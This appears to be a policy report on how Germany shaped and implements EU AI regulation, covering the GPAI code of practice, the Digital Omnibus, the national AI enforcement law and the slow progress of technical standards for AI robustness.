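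| What Germany wanted in 2023 | What the Act contains | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules for applications, not for the technology | A separate chapter of duties for GPAI models | Lost |
| No second tier for the strongest models | Extra duties for models with systemic risk | Lost |
| Codes of conduct in place of binding norms | A voluntary code as one way to meet binding duties | Mostly lost |
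| No sanctions at first | Fines in the law, but no enforcement by the AI Office in the first year | Partly won |
| Model cards | Mandatory documentation, with more detail | Won, in a stricter form |
| A clear distinction between models and systems | Separate definitions and separate supervision | Won |

Germany also gained from cuts to the Parliament's proposal. Corporate Europe Observatory says negotiators deleted most of its binding duties, including fundamental rights checks, and kept little more than transparency rules for models below the threshold. The group considers this a victory for the industry. That is fair for those models, but Article 55, which covers models above the threshold, is stricter than anything in the joint paper.

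In a press release four days after the deal, Aleph Alpha (2023) "moderately" welcomed the compromise but complained about vague legal terms and extra work for small providers. Andrulis later called the text "fine" and said it had improved significantly "on the finish line".

### The code of practice

Germany had wanted a code of practice instead of binding rules, but the code published on 10 July 2025 supplements them. Independent experts wrote it in a process with nearly 1,000 participants. Signing is voluntary, but the duties in the Act apply either way. A company that signs and follows the code can more easily show that it meets them. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53 and are for all GPAI providers, while the safety and security chapter corresponds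 to Article 55 and concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

At least two German companies are on the Commission's list of signatories to the code: Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs, a maker of image models from Freiburg. The list also includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral AI. Meta refused to sign because it thought the code restricted innovation (Kroet, 2025), and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

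Aleph Alpha did the reverse. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models*, reports that the company told the AI Office it would endorse the chapters on transparency and copyright but not the one on systemic risk, because it had stopped developing frontier models and now sold AI products to businesses, some of them adapted from other companies' models. This is consistent with the Act, which imposes systemic-risk duties only on companies that have a model with systemic risk. By signing only those two chapters, Aleph Alpha did not commit to testing for dangerous capabilities.

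Aleph Alpha says in *A Signature and a Stance* that it helped draft the code, and praises the code's transparency, lighter duties for small providers and enforcement through dialogue. Two years earlier, the company had wanted no rules for models. By 2025 it was building on other companies' models, so it stood to gain from the documentation that Article 53 requires their developers to provide.

### Merz and the Digital Omnibus

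During their coalition talks in 2025, before the AI Act had fully taken effect, the CDU/CSU and the SPD discussed revising it to make it more "innovation-friendly", according to a leaked memo described by BeBeez. German start-ups supported the idea, though Andrulis told Sifted he worried that reopening the law would take a while and create new uncertainty.

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. Chancellor Friedrich Merz set out what Germany wanted from the reform at the Hannover industrial fair in April 2026, promising to work for lighter AI rules in general and, if possible, to release industrial AI from the "corset" of EU regulation. *Der Kanzler und das KI-»Korsett«* (Edinger, 2026), a critical report in the left-wing daily *junge Welt*, says the speech came amid pressure from industry, including a threat by the head of Siemens to direct most of a planned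 billion euros of AI investment to the United States and China.

Merz's ministers took the same position. When an expert commission on competition and AI presented its recommendations, economics minister Katherina Reiche said industrial AI was a chance to shape the next industrial revolution from Germany. Digital minister Karsten Wildberger said Europe must not be the "world champion in regulating", according to Naanoo's *Regierung will mit neuer KI-Strategie Innovationen "entfesseln"*.

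Much of the dispute was about Annex I of the AI Act, which lists EU product safety laws in two sections. For products covered by Section A, such as toys and lifts, the Act's high-risk duties apply on top of the product law. For those covered by Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the AI requirements apply to manufacturers mainly through the product law.

One example is a metal press with a camera that stops the machine when it detects a hand. If machinery is listed in Section A and the camera system counts as high-risk, the manufacturer must meet both the machinery rules and the AI Act's requirements on training data, human oversight and risk management. If machinery is listed in Section B, the manufacturer deals mainly with the machinery rules.

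Edinger warns that a blanket exemption for industry would remove most of this protection. A manufacturer would answer that an unsafe press is illegal under machinery law whether or not it contains AI. Who is right depends on whether the machinery rules require the checks that a learning system needs, such as whether its training images included hands in dark gloves.

The disagreement over Annex I delayed a deal that negotiators had expected in late April, according to Mondaq (2026). The Parliament approved the result on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records the vote), and the Omnibus took effect on 27 July. It brought manufacturers two kinds of relief:

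- **More time.** High-risk duties for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, due in August 2026 under the original Act, now begin on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products move from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.
- **Fewer overlapping rules for machinery.** Tech Jack Solutions reported that the provisional deal moved machinery from Section A to Section B, though it had only one legal source for this. The final regulation does amend the EU's Machinery Regulation, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes, which fits the report.

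That is less than Merz asked for. Machinery is a large part of German industry, but industrial AI is also used in other products, and a delay only postpones the rules. Although the Omnibus loosened parts of the Act, it also added new prohibited practices, according to Cooley.

### What the Omnibus left in place for frontier models

None of this relief applies to the duties of GPAI providers. Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025. According to the timetable in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025), the AI Office has been able to enforce them for new models since August 2026 and can do so for older ones from August 2027. The Omnibus even widened the AI Office's remit.

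Both sets of rules can apply to one product. If the manufacturer of the press adds an assistant that runs on an American frontier model, the Omnibus may spare the manufacturer some paperwork for the press, but the American provider still has to test its model for systemic risks. The passage about the corset in Merz's speech was about factories. The speech is easy to read as a call to deregulate frontier AI because public debate often treats both sets of rules as "the AI Act". His broader promise of lighter AI rules could cover models too, but he did not single them out.

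Still, Germany's 2026 position is in tension with its 2023 one. In 2023 it argued that the law should regulate applications and spare the models, because the risks lie in applications. In 2026 it asked to spare a large class of applications. The two demands are compatible if product safety law already covers the industrial risks well enough. Otherwise, they mainly share a wish to protect whichever part of the AI economy Germany hopes to win.

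### The next eighteen months

The government explained that wish most fully in November 2026, when its AI taskforce reported. According to passages in Rhein-Zeitung's *Digitalgipfel* (2026), Germany risks falling steadily further behind the United States and China despite strong research, and the window for narrowing the gap "is closing soon". The taskforce considers the next 12 to 18 months decisive. It believes that countries that fail to build their own technology, skills and infrastructure in time will depend on other people's decisions in the long run.

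It set targets for 2030:

- At least 80 percent of large companies and 55 percent of small and medium-sized ones use AI.
- The number of AI start-ups triples.
- AI accounts for more than 10 percent of economic output.
- Data centre capacity for AI grows by 300 percent from its 2025 level, which means it quadruples.

Most of these targets are about using AI, where Germany starts from a fairly good position. A Cisco survey cited by Edinger found that 65 percent of German industrial firms already used AI in production, compared with 56 percent worldwide. According to *Bundesregierung legt neuen KI-Fahrplan vor*, the taskforce wants German providers to compete mainly with highly specialised industrial models and wants the state to help them as a major early customer. It relies on foreign general frontier models and plans to work more closely with France and Canada on alternatives. Relief for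 factories mattered more to Berlin in 2026 than relief for model developers because Germany had many factories and hardly any model developers.

The 18-month figure seems to be a political judgement. The quoted passages give no calculation to support it, and the targets run to 2030. The taskforce also states that its targets neither justify spending nor bind future budgets, which is odd if the next 18 months will decide the outcome.

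If the window starts in November 2026, it will close between November 2027 and May 2028. The Omnibus postpones the high-risk duties for AI in products until August 2028, so the window will close before manufacturers have to meet them. Providers of frontier models get no such delay, and German companies that build on those models will rely on the AI Office to check the models.

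## What can German authorities do under the national AI law?

Since 29 July 2026, German authorities can inspect AI systems, demand documents about them, order them off the market and fine the companies behind them. They have no such powers over the frontier models inside those systems, because the national AI law (KI-MIG), in the form the Bundesrat let pass, applies only to AI systems. The law names the authorities that enforce the EU's AI Act in Germany and gives them their powers. Companies' duties come mainly from the AI Act itself.

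### Who supervises which systems

The Bundesnetzagentur supervises every AI system that the law does not assign to another authority. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, that includes AI in radio equipment and in sensitive areas such as critical infrastructure, education and the management of workers. The exceptions take up most of § 2:

- Authorities that already check products such as medical devices under EU safety law also check the AI in those products.
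- BaFin supervises AI with a direct connection to regulated financial business. That covers a bank's credit scoring but not the software it uses to choose new staff, which falls to the Bundesnetzagentur.
- The Länder supervise AI that their own public bodies use, and AI that media companies use for journalism or advertising.
- The finance ministry has a say over AI in the federal tax administration. The Bundesnetzagentur needs its agreement to enforce the Act there. If the two cannot agree by a deadline that the agency sets, the ministry takes over the case and ends up supervising its own tax officials.

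The national AI law does not give data protection authorities their own area to supervise, but other authorities must involve them when a case affects their responsibilities. Data protection authorities also assess whether a company in a regulatory sandbox may reuse personal data.

The law also creates two bodies inside the Bundesnetzagentur. One of them, the coordination and competence centre, helps other authorities with difficult decisions and tries to get them to answer the same legal question the same way. It cannot overrule a Land authority. In its reply to the Bundesrat, the Bundesregierung (2026) argued that the constitution forbids such "mixed administration" by federal and Land bodies.

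The other body, the AI market surveillance chamber, supervises high-risk AI in law enforcement, border control, the courts and elections. It takes no instructions and reports to the Bundestag every year, with the first report due by 31 March 2027. Its three members are the Bundesnetzagentur's president and vice-presidents. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the bill that went to the Bundestag, describes part of the agency as subject to the BMDS's supervision. The three members may therefore answer to a ministry in their agency roles, even though the chamber itself takes no instructions.

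The Bundesrat (2026) doubted that this satisfies EU law. It reads Article 74(8) of the AI Act as allowing only a data protection authority, or a body that meets the EU's rules on data protection in criminal justice, to supervise these areas. The government replied that the chamber meets those rules. It relies on the independence clause, which also puts the agency's staff under the chamber's sole direction while they work for it. The critics object to who the members are, which the clause does not change.

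The chamber also covers less than its list of subjects suggests, because it does not supervise public bodies of the Länder. For example, it can examine a system that the Federal Police uses, but not one that the Bavarian police uses.

### Powers and fines

Under § 11, all these authorities have the powers in the EU's general market surveillance regulation as well as those in the AI Act. Officials can enter business premises during normal hours, and at other times only to prevent an urgent danger to public safety. They can bring in outside technicians and examine a system remotely through an API, the interface that lets one program use another. For example, an official could send a chatbot several thousand test questions. The official could also learn a good deal about the underlying model this way, but could act only against the chatbot.

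If a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the authority follows the procedure in Article 79, which can end in a provisional ban. Companies can sue, but a lawsuit does not suspend BaFin's orders or product regulators' orders on medical devices and radio equipment. The KI-MIG has no such rule for the hiring or education systems that the Bundesnetzagentur supervises, so a lawsuit could delay an order on those systems.

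Fines come in two tiers. Article 99 of the AI Act sets the maximums for more serious breaches, such as prohibited practices. The KI-MIG adds fines of up to 50,000 euros for other breaches, such as withholding documentation from an authority or using certain high-risk systems without explaining a decision to the person affected. A large company may prefer to pay 50,000 euros rather than hand over embarrassing documents. Public bodies are exempt from both tiers.

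The lower tier of fines refers to the AI Act in its version of 13 June 2024, but the Digital Omnibus amended the Act two days before the KI-MIG took effect. If the Omnibus changed one of the duties this tier covers, a company could argue that the fine no longer matches the duty.

### Sandboxes and real-world tests

A regulatory sandbox (*Reallabor*) lets a company develop and test an AI system under an authority's guidance before selling it. The Bundesnetzagentur must run at least one, and other market surveillance authorities may open their own. The AI Act gives smaller companies priority access, which the KI-MIG extends to universities, research institutes and their spin-offs.

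The Bundesrat warned that companies would find it hard to train and test systems in a sandbox without technical infrastructure. The government answered that its bill already covered the costs. The bill gives the Bundesnetzagentur 6.3 million euros a year in running costs, but this must also pay for other IT and a connection to the EU's database. That is far too little to train a frontier model. It might be enough to help a small company find out whether its product, built on someone else's model, counts as high-risk.

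Companies can also test high-risk systems under real conditions outside a sandbox if the competent authority approves. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the test counts as approved. This protects start-ups from slow officials, but an overworked authority can end up approving a test without having read the plan.

### How the law came about

The AI Act gave member states until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), the ministry's first public version of the law, dates from that September. The cabinet approved a revised bill, which the government sent to the Bundesrat as especially urgent on 13 February 2026. The Bundesrat gave its opinion on 27 March, and the Bundestag passed an amended version on 11 June. The Bundesrat let that version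 through, and the Federal President signed it on 22 July. It took effect on 29 July, almost a year after the EU's deadline.

The basic structure survived from the ministry's draft, but the number of exceptions grew.

| Feature | Draft of September 2025 | Law of July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default authority | Bundesnetzagentur | Unchanged |
| AI in regulated products | Existing product regulators | Unchanged in principle; machinery now follows its own rules |
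| BaFin | Only high-risk systems | All AI systems directly connected with regulated financial business |
| Public bodies of the Länder | No separate rule on who supervises them | Authorities that each Land names |
| Media companies | No separate rule | Authorities under Land law |
| Federal tax administration | No separate rule | Bundesnetzagentur, with the finance ministry's agreement |
| Independent chamber | The agency's president and vice-presidents | Same members |
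| Coordination centre | Helps on request, coordinates | Also offers training and recommendations for inspections |
| Central complaints office | Bundesnetzagentur | Unchanged |

### The dispute over scattered responsibility

The Bundesrat objected above all to the number of authorities. It feared that they would interpret the AI Act differently, examine the same systems several times and compete for the same few specialists. Its best example was tax software, which the Länder develop together, with one Land programming a tool that all of them use. Under the bill, up to sixteen authorities could each have assessed the same program. The Bundesrat wanted the assessment in the Land that developed the tool to count for the others. The government said it would examine the idea, but the final law has no such clause.

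The Bundesrat proposed giving all supervision of AI in products to the Bundesnetzagentur. The government refused, arguing that nobody can judge the risk of an AI system separately from the machine or medical device it is part of. It added that the industries concerned had widely asked to keep the authorities they already knew. An inspector of medical devices knows what a dangerous dose is but may never have tested a language model, and the reverse is probably true at the Bundesnetzagentur. The coordination centre is supposed to close this gap, but it can only advise.

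The Bundesrat and the federal government also disagreed about the bill's cost estimates. The bill estimates the annual cost to public authorities at about 49 million euros, two thirds of it for the Länder and municipalities. It puts their one-off costs at 28,000 euros, or 1,750 euros per Land. The Bundesrat called this unrealistic and said that the Länder had not had time to make valid estimates. The government defended the figure, saying it was extrapolated from Länder that account for 76.5 percent of market surveillance at Land level. But the size of that sample does little to make the estimate reliable if the Länder were guessing, and 1,750 euros would hardly cover the cost of setting up a new authority.

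The Länder also asked for a year to prepare before taking over supervision of their own public bodies. The government rejected this too. The Bundesnetzagentur would have supervised those bodies during that year, and the government had serious constitutional doubts about a federal agency doing so.

On the day the law took effect, the Bundesnetzagentur announced that the Länder may delegate the supervision of AI systems to it, which is puzzling given those doubts. The Bundesrat had asked for a clause allowing such delegation by treaty, but § 2 does not contain one. A Land that wants to delegate would probably need a separate legal basis, which would raise the constitutional question again.

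### What the Bundestag changed

The digital committee heard ten experts on 23 March, among them Robert Kilian of the German AI Association, Klaus Müller of the Bundesnetzagentur and Claudia Plattner of the BSI. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), the committee's report, records the amendments that followed:

- The coordination centre can offer training and non-binding recommendations on its own initiative.
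- A committee of federal and Land authorities discusses actual cases, also without binding anyone.
- The Bundesnetzagentur publishes a directory of the competent authorities.
- It also keeps a non-public register of high-risk AI in critical infrastructure.
- The government must evaluate the structure of authorities within 18 months and again within three years.

These changes make the system easier to use but leave it scattered. The first evaluation may also come too early. It is due by the end of January 2028, about eight weeks after the duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit begin on 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products will not yet have begun.

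In the committee, the governing CDU/CSU and SPD voted for the bill, the AfD and the Greens voted against it, and Die Linke abstained. The AfD complained about bureaucracy and unpaid costs for the Länder. The Greens wanted more staff and clearer responsibilities, and shared Die Linke's doubts about the chamber's independence.

The Bundestag passed a modest resolution alongside the law. According to the text sent to the Bundesrat, the government should regularly check whether the Bundesnetzagentur's advice to companies and public bodies is efficient, effective and practical, and the agency should develop indicators to measure this. The resolution includes no request for indicators of how many dangerous systems the authorities find. The digital committee will discuss the law with outside experts twice a year, and the Bundestag wants to keep working towards a "one-stop shop" within the federal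 system.

### Where German powers stop

The KI-MIG has no rules on GPAI models. The digital committee's report lists the parts of the AI Act that German market surveillance authorities enforce: the bans, the rules for high-risk systems, the transparency duties and the monitoring of systems already on the market. The list does not include the chapter on GPAI models. The Bundesnetzagentur contributes to AISI Deutschland, but the KI-MIG gives it no powers over models for that work.

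The Bundesnetzagentur therefore has to send a request to the AI Office whenever only a model's provider can fix a problem. The KI-MIG adds no procedure for such a request and no deadline for an answer. It does cover messages from the AI Office, which the Bundesnetzagentur receives as Germany's single point of contact and forwards to the right authority.

German authorities also have to report to the Commission when a system breaks the rules and the problem extends beyond Germany (Article 79), or when a system complies with the Act but is still dangerous (Article 82). The second case could easily arise if a model had an ability that nobody had tested for. All these reports go through the Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health.

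Such reports are about individual systems, but together they could reveal a problem in a shared model. If authorities in three countries report the same failure in three products that use the same model, the AI Office has a reason to examine it. The Greens wanted Germany to look for such patterns, and their rejected motion called for a systematic analysis of all complaints, partly to recognise possible systemic risks early. This would have been a cheap addition to the complaints office, but it would have worked best for faults that already hurt people. A rejected job applicant can complain about a hiring tool, but nobody is likely to complain about a model's ability to design a pathogen before someone has used it.

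The Omnibus gave the AI Office supervision of most systems that a company builds on its own model. It also removed machinery from the part of the AI Act that German product regulators enforce under the KI-MIG. The digital committee's report confirms the change for machinery and says that the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. Those requirements will determine, for example, whether the maker of a metal press has to train its camera system on images of hands in dark gloves.

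An amendment that came with the KI-MIG extends Germany's whistleblower protection law to breaches of the AI Act. The extension isn't limited to breaches involving AI systems, so it seems to cover models too. An employee in Germany who reports that a developer skipped a required safety test on its model could therefore have legal protection, even though the Bundesnetzagentur could not punish the developer.

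### A dangerous answer in a hospital

Suppose a German hospital uses an AI assistant that suggests drug doses. A Munich start-up makes the assistant, sells it as a medical device and runs it on a US company's frontier model. The assistant recommends ten times the safe dose of a blood thinner, and a nurse notices in time.

The nurse can complain to the Bundesnetzagentur, which has to forward the complaint to the competent authority and tell her which one that is. For a medical device, it is the authority that already checks such devices, usually a Land authority. That authority can demand the start-up's documents, query the assistant remotely and inspect the hospital. If its officials know little about language models, they can get help from the Bundesnetzagentur's centre or consult the AI Act's scientific panel of experts.

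If the assistant proves dangerous and breaks the rules, the authority can order the start-up to correct or withdraw it, and the start-up has to obey even while it sues. Who can act against whom depends on each party's role:

| Party | Who can investigate and give orders | Who can impose a fine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start-up | Medical-device authority | Medical-device authority |
| Private hospital | Medical-device authority | Medical-device authority |
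| Public hospital | Medical-device authority or the authority that the Land names for its public bodies | Nobody |
| US developer of the model | AI Office | European Commission |

The public hospital could fall under either of two authorities, because the assistant is a medical device but a public body of a Land or a city is using it, and § 2 does not specify which authority takes precedence. A Land can avoid the problem by naming the same authority for both tasks. Before acting against a public hospital, the authority normally has to let the hospital's own supervisors comment, but it can skip this step if the danger is urgent.

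In December 2026 the authority could not yet use all of these powers. The AI Act's high-risk duties for medical devices begin in August 2028, so it could not fine the start-up for breaking them before then. It would have to rely mostly on medical-device law, which it also enforces.

The start-up could add a check that blocks implausible doses or switch to another model, but neither would fix the original model. The medical-device authority can ask the start-up what the US developer told it about the model's limits. It cannot order the developer to retrain or retest the model, which would be a matter for the AI Office.

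If a doctor had instead typed the question into a general chatbot that the US developer runs itself, a complaint to the Bundesnetzagentur would normally be about a system that no German authority supervises.

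## Who writes the technical standards for AI safety?

Private standards bodies write the technical standards for AI safety, with experts from companies, testing firms, research institutes and a few interest groups. The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be robust, for example, but doesn't specify how robust they must be or how a company should check. Technical standards are meant to provide these details. In October 2026, the EU gave legal effect to the first one, which covers quality management. The standard on robustness was still a new project at that point, and the work did not cover frontier models.

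### How a legal duty becomes a test

The AI Act classes a program that marks school exams as high-risk. From 2 December 2027, such a program will need what the European Commission's *Article 15* page calls "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity".

For a program that marks school essays, accuracy is how often it gives the right mark. Robustness is whether it still does so under worse conditions, such as a blurred scan or an essay full of typing errors. The Act treats deliberate manipulation separately, as a matter of cybersecurity, for example when a pupil hides the sentence "give this essay full marks" in the margin.

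To test the robustness of a program that marks essays, testers could take essays it marked correctly, make 3,000 copies with random blurring and typing errors, and count how many marks change by more than one grade. If none do, they can be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate for such copies is below 1 in 1,000. (At a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 passes in a row would be 0.999^3000, or about 5 percent.) A draft standard from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, covers statistical methods of this general kind for neural networks.

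Statistics can't settle whether 1 in 1,000 is good enough for a school exam, or whether blurring and typing errors are the right things to vary. The Act leaves much of that to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries. The process goes roughly as follows:

1. The Commission requests a standard. Its request for the AI Act covers areas such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and robustness, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.
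2. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, called JTC 21, writes a draft. The national bodies send most of the experts.
3. The Commission checks whether the draft could later gain legal effect.
4. The national bodies hold a public enquiry, in which anyone with a stake in the matter can comment, even without belonging to a standards body.
5. The national bodies vote on the final text.
6. The Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. For this, the standard needs an annex that shows which of its clauses cover which parts of the law.

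Once the Commission has cited the text, it is a harmonised standard, and authorities have to presume that a product meeting it complies with the duties it covers. The start-up can ignore the standard and show compliance in its own way, but it then has to persuade the authority that its tests were good enough. The Bundesnetzagentur can still act against a program that meets the standard if it finds that the program fails pupils because of blurred scans.

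### How far the robustness standard had got

Work on robustness went through almost two years of this process and then returned to an early stage. In November 2024 the committee circulated a working draft of an "AI trustworthiness framework" to national experts, according to StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024). The framework was meant to cover logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness together.

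The committee later split it into parts, and accuracy and robustness became Part 2. *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps produce, gave 11 February 2026 as the expected start of the public enquiry on that part. The enquiry apparently never took place. By July 2026, Part 2 covered transparency, and the list in *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), on the Luxembourg government site Portail Qualité, had no part on robustness. Robustness returned on 4 August as a new project, Part 5, according to the *AI trustworthiness framework* page of DIN, the German standards body. DIN listed no draft of Part 5 that month.

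The renumbering is confusing for anyone looking for the text. An older DIN page for Part 2, which lists a draft dated January 2027, still has the title "Accuracy and robustness" above a summary about transparency. A company that ordered the draft for its title would get rules on transparency instead. An interim robustness guide from the Spanish AI authority AESIA also refers to Part 2.

Work on the quality management standard, EN 18286, went much faster. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* dates its adoption to July 2026, and Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced its citation in October. A provider that follows the standard benefits from the presumption for Article 17, on quality management, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), but not for Article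 15.

| Step | Quality management (Article 17) | Robustness (Article 15) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request from the Commission | Yes | Yes |
| Public enquiry | Closed on 22 January 2026 | Planned for 11 February 2026; new project since 4 August |
| Adoption by CEN and CENELEC | 12 July 2026 | Not yet |
| Citation in the Official Journal | Announced on 19 October 2026 | Not yet |

The first standard took about nine months from the end of its enquiry to its citation. At that pace, the robustness enquiry would have to end by early March 2027 for the Commission to cite the standard by 2 December 2027, when the duties for exam-marking programs begin. An enquiry takes about three months, so the draft would have to go out around December 2026. Even then, if the gap between adoption and citation were the same as for quality management, the start-up would have the final text only about three months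 before it had to comply. The presumption of conformity would begin only on the day the duties took effect.

Other parts of the package are further along. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), its *prEN 18282* on cybersecurity, and a draft on logging all went to enquiry in May 2026. *prEN 18282* is planned for publication in January 2027.

The Commission blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise, according to the ETUC newsletter. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* fits that account, since it is a public appeal for experts on those two subjects. Robustness is also harder to standardise than quality management. A quality management standard can require a company to record who approves a product and who handles complaints, but a robustness standard has to address how much failure is tolerable, which differs between an exam, a loan and a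 border check. The planned part on accuracy is "not specific to any particular sector", according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. If the robustness part follows the same approach, it will probably require companies to choose and justify their own thresholds.

### What the German contributors have produced

DIN represents Germany in CEN. DKE, its counterpart for electrical engineering and information technology, represents Germany in CENELEC and is run by the engineering association VDE. A DIN working group called "Trustworthiness" handles the robustness part for Germany. StandICT.eu lists a German, Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug, as one of three convenors involved in the part on accuracy.

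DIN and DKE are best known in this field for their AI standardisation roadmap, which they wrote on behalf of the economics ministry. The first edition came out in 2020. More than 570 experts worked on the second, which identified 116 needs for standards. It was published in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release and too soon to take much account of it. The roadmap lists the standards that are missing but contains no tests. Like the rest of German policy at the time, it approaches AI by intended use, with chapters on medicine, mobility, industrial automation, energy and finance.

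Germany also had a 43-page specification on AI robustness, DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), long before the European project. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* explains that a temporary consortium wrote and approved it. This procedure is faster than producing a full standard because the consortium's members only have to agree among themselves, but the resulting specification carries less weight and gives a company no presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

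DIN sells standards, so it has a financial interest in how the system works. It charges at least 90.50 euros for the draft on logging alone. In October 2026 the Commission proposed free access to standards developed under EU law, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. This would help the exam start-up, which may need half a dozen standards, but could reduce DIN's income.

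Fraunhofer IAIS, a research institute near Bonn, published an AI assessment catalogue in 2021. It covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability (including robustness), safety and security, and data protection. A developer first works out how much harm a failure could do, then sets measurable targets, documents what it did to meet them and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. The assessor judges that argument. The exam program's developer, for example, might have to explain why it tested blurred scans but not torn pages. This demands more than a checklist, but two competent assessors could reach different verdicts. Fraunhofer institutes earn much of their money from contracts and funded projects, so IAIS benefits if companies and ministries want AI assessments.

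Its sister institute in Berlin, Fraunhofer FOKUS, has taken a simpler approach. The institute's *Article 15* page turns the article into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a provider has completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult conditions. A yes does not by itself show that the system did well in those tests.

The TÜV organisations are private companies that inspect cars, lifts, medical devices and much else. Several of them founded the TÜV AI.Lab as a joint venture in 2023. The lab works on methods for testing AI systems and offers a free online tool that helps companies find their systems' risk class under the AI Act. The TÜV association has long called for mandatory independent tests of high-risk AI, which its members would be paid to carry out.

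The Act gives testing bodies less than they wanted. Outside regulated products, most providers of high-risk systems, such as exam-marking programs, assess their own systems. Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may do so only if they have applied harmonised standards or equivalent EU specifications. Otherwise they need an outside testing body. Delays to the standards therefore create more work for testing bodies, but only for biometric systems.

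The TÜV companies' interest doesn't make their argument wrong, and a start-up that tests its own product has at least as strong a reason to find that it passed. Independent tests are most useful where buyers and affected people can't judge quality for themselves. A pupil, for example, usually can't tell whether a low mark came from the essay or from the scan. Such tests are less useful when the tester has no agreed threshold to test against, as was the case for robustness in 2026.

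MISSION KI, an initiative that the science academy acatech runs with money from the digital ministry, published a quality standard in 2025 for AI systems below the high-risk class. It is voluntary. Fraunhofer IAIS, the TÜV AI.Lab, VDE and the consultancy PwC helped develop it. A start-up can use a good result to win customers, and testers gain a market where the law requires no test. The ministry gets something to show for its promise of trustworthy German AI. The same few organisations turn up in most of these projects, which means that they know what works in practice, but also that they help decide how much testing Germany needs. (The BSI adds its own guidance on AI security.)

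### Why a frontier model is harder to test than an exam program

All of these schemes are designed for products with a specific purpose. A program that grades exams has known inputs, teachers can say what the right mark would have been, and a school authority can decide how many errors to accept. A frontier model has no single purpose, so nobody can list the conditions under which it has to work, and the worst outcomes come from things it does too well rather than from failures.

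The statistical result from 3,000 random copies holds only for random changes, and an attacker doesn't choose changes at random. If one phrase in a million made a model give out instructions for an attack, a test of 3,000 random phrases would have about a 0.3 percent chance of including it. An attacker can keep trying phrases until one works and then share it with everyone.

Tests for dangerous capabilities have the further problem that they must use substitutes for the real task. Testers can't responsibly have someone make a pathogen to see whether a model helps, so they ask the model questions about virology or watch it solve harmless laboratory problems. High scores don't prove that a real attacker would succeed, and testers may get low scores only because they gave up early or didn't give the model the right tools. There is no agreed test or passing score, and even a German laboratory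 with long experience of checking medical devices would have to start almost from scratch.

The AI Act allows for harmonised standards on GPAI models, but JTC 21's work concerns high-risk AI systems, according to the Council of the EU's presentation *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) examine Articles 15 and 55 in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. Article 55, which covers models with systemic risk, requires cybersecurity but doesn't mention robustness. For now, GPAI providers can rely on the EU code of practice to show they meet their duties.

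The code largely regulates how a company manages risk. Under one commitment, providers are to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and giving assurance that it works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is devoted to interpreting this commitment and includes a detailed checklist. An auditor can check whether a company has named the right people and given them enough staff and computing power, but the company could pass that check and still release a model that is good at attacking waterworks.

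The first harmonised standard for AI systems is also about management, so it has the same limitation. It is easier to agree on who should be responsible than on what a system must withstand. The exam program will probably get its performance tests within a few years, because the knowledge for them exists, but the research needed to test for dangerous capabilities still has to be done. Working towards common standards is one of the tasks of AISI Deutschland.

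The slow pace of standard-setting makes this worse. The Brussels Times reports that a European standard takes six years on average and that the Commission wants to cut that to four. Little more than three years passed between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos. A standard that named specific tests for frontier models could be out of date before anyone had to follow it.

German testing expertise is therefore strongest where AI now does most of its harm, in products and in decisions about individual people. It also helps somewhat with frontier models. If a program that marks exams runs on a frontier model, testing the program's robustness will reveal some of the model's weaknesses, but only those that affect marking.

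### Too slow for companies, too private for the critics

Companies complain that they have to prepare for duties without knowing how to meet them. The Commission largely agreed, and in November 2025 it proposed that the high-risk duties should begin only once standards and other support were available. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will begin even if the standards are late again. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the late standards were one reason for the postponement and advises companies not to count on another.

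CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the development of standards by allowing themselves to skip the final vote if the public enquiry goes well, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). When they skip the vote, comments from the enquiry have to wait for the next version of the standard. The two organisations called this measure exceptional and temporary. According to the law firm CMS, several members of JTC 21 warned that it could undermine consensus.

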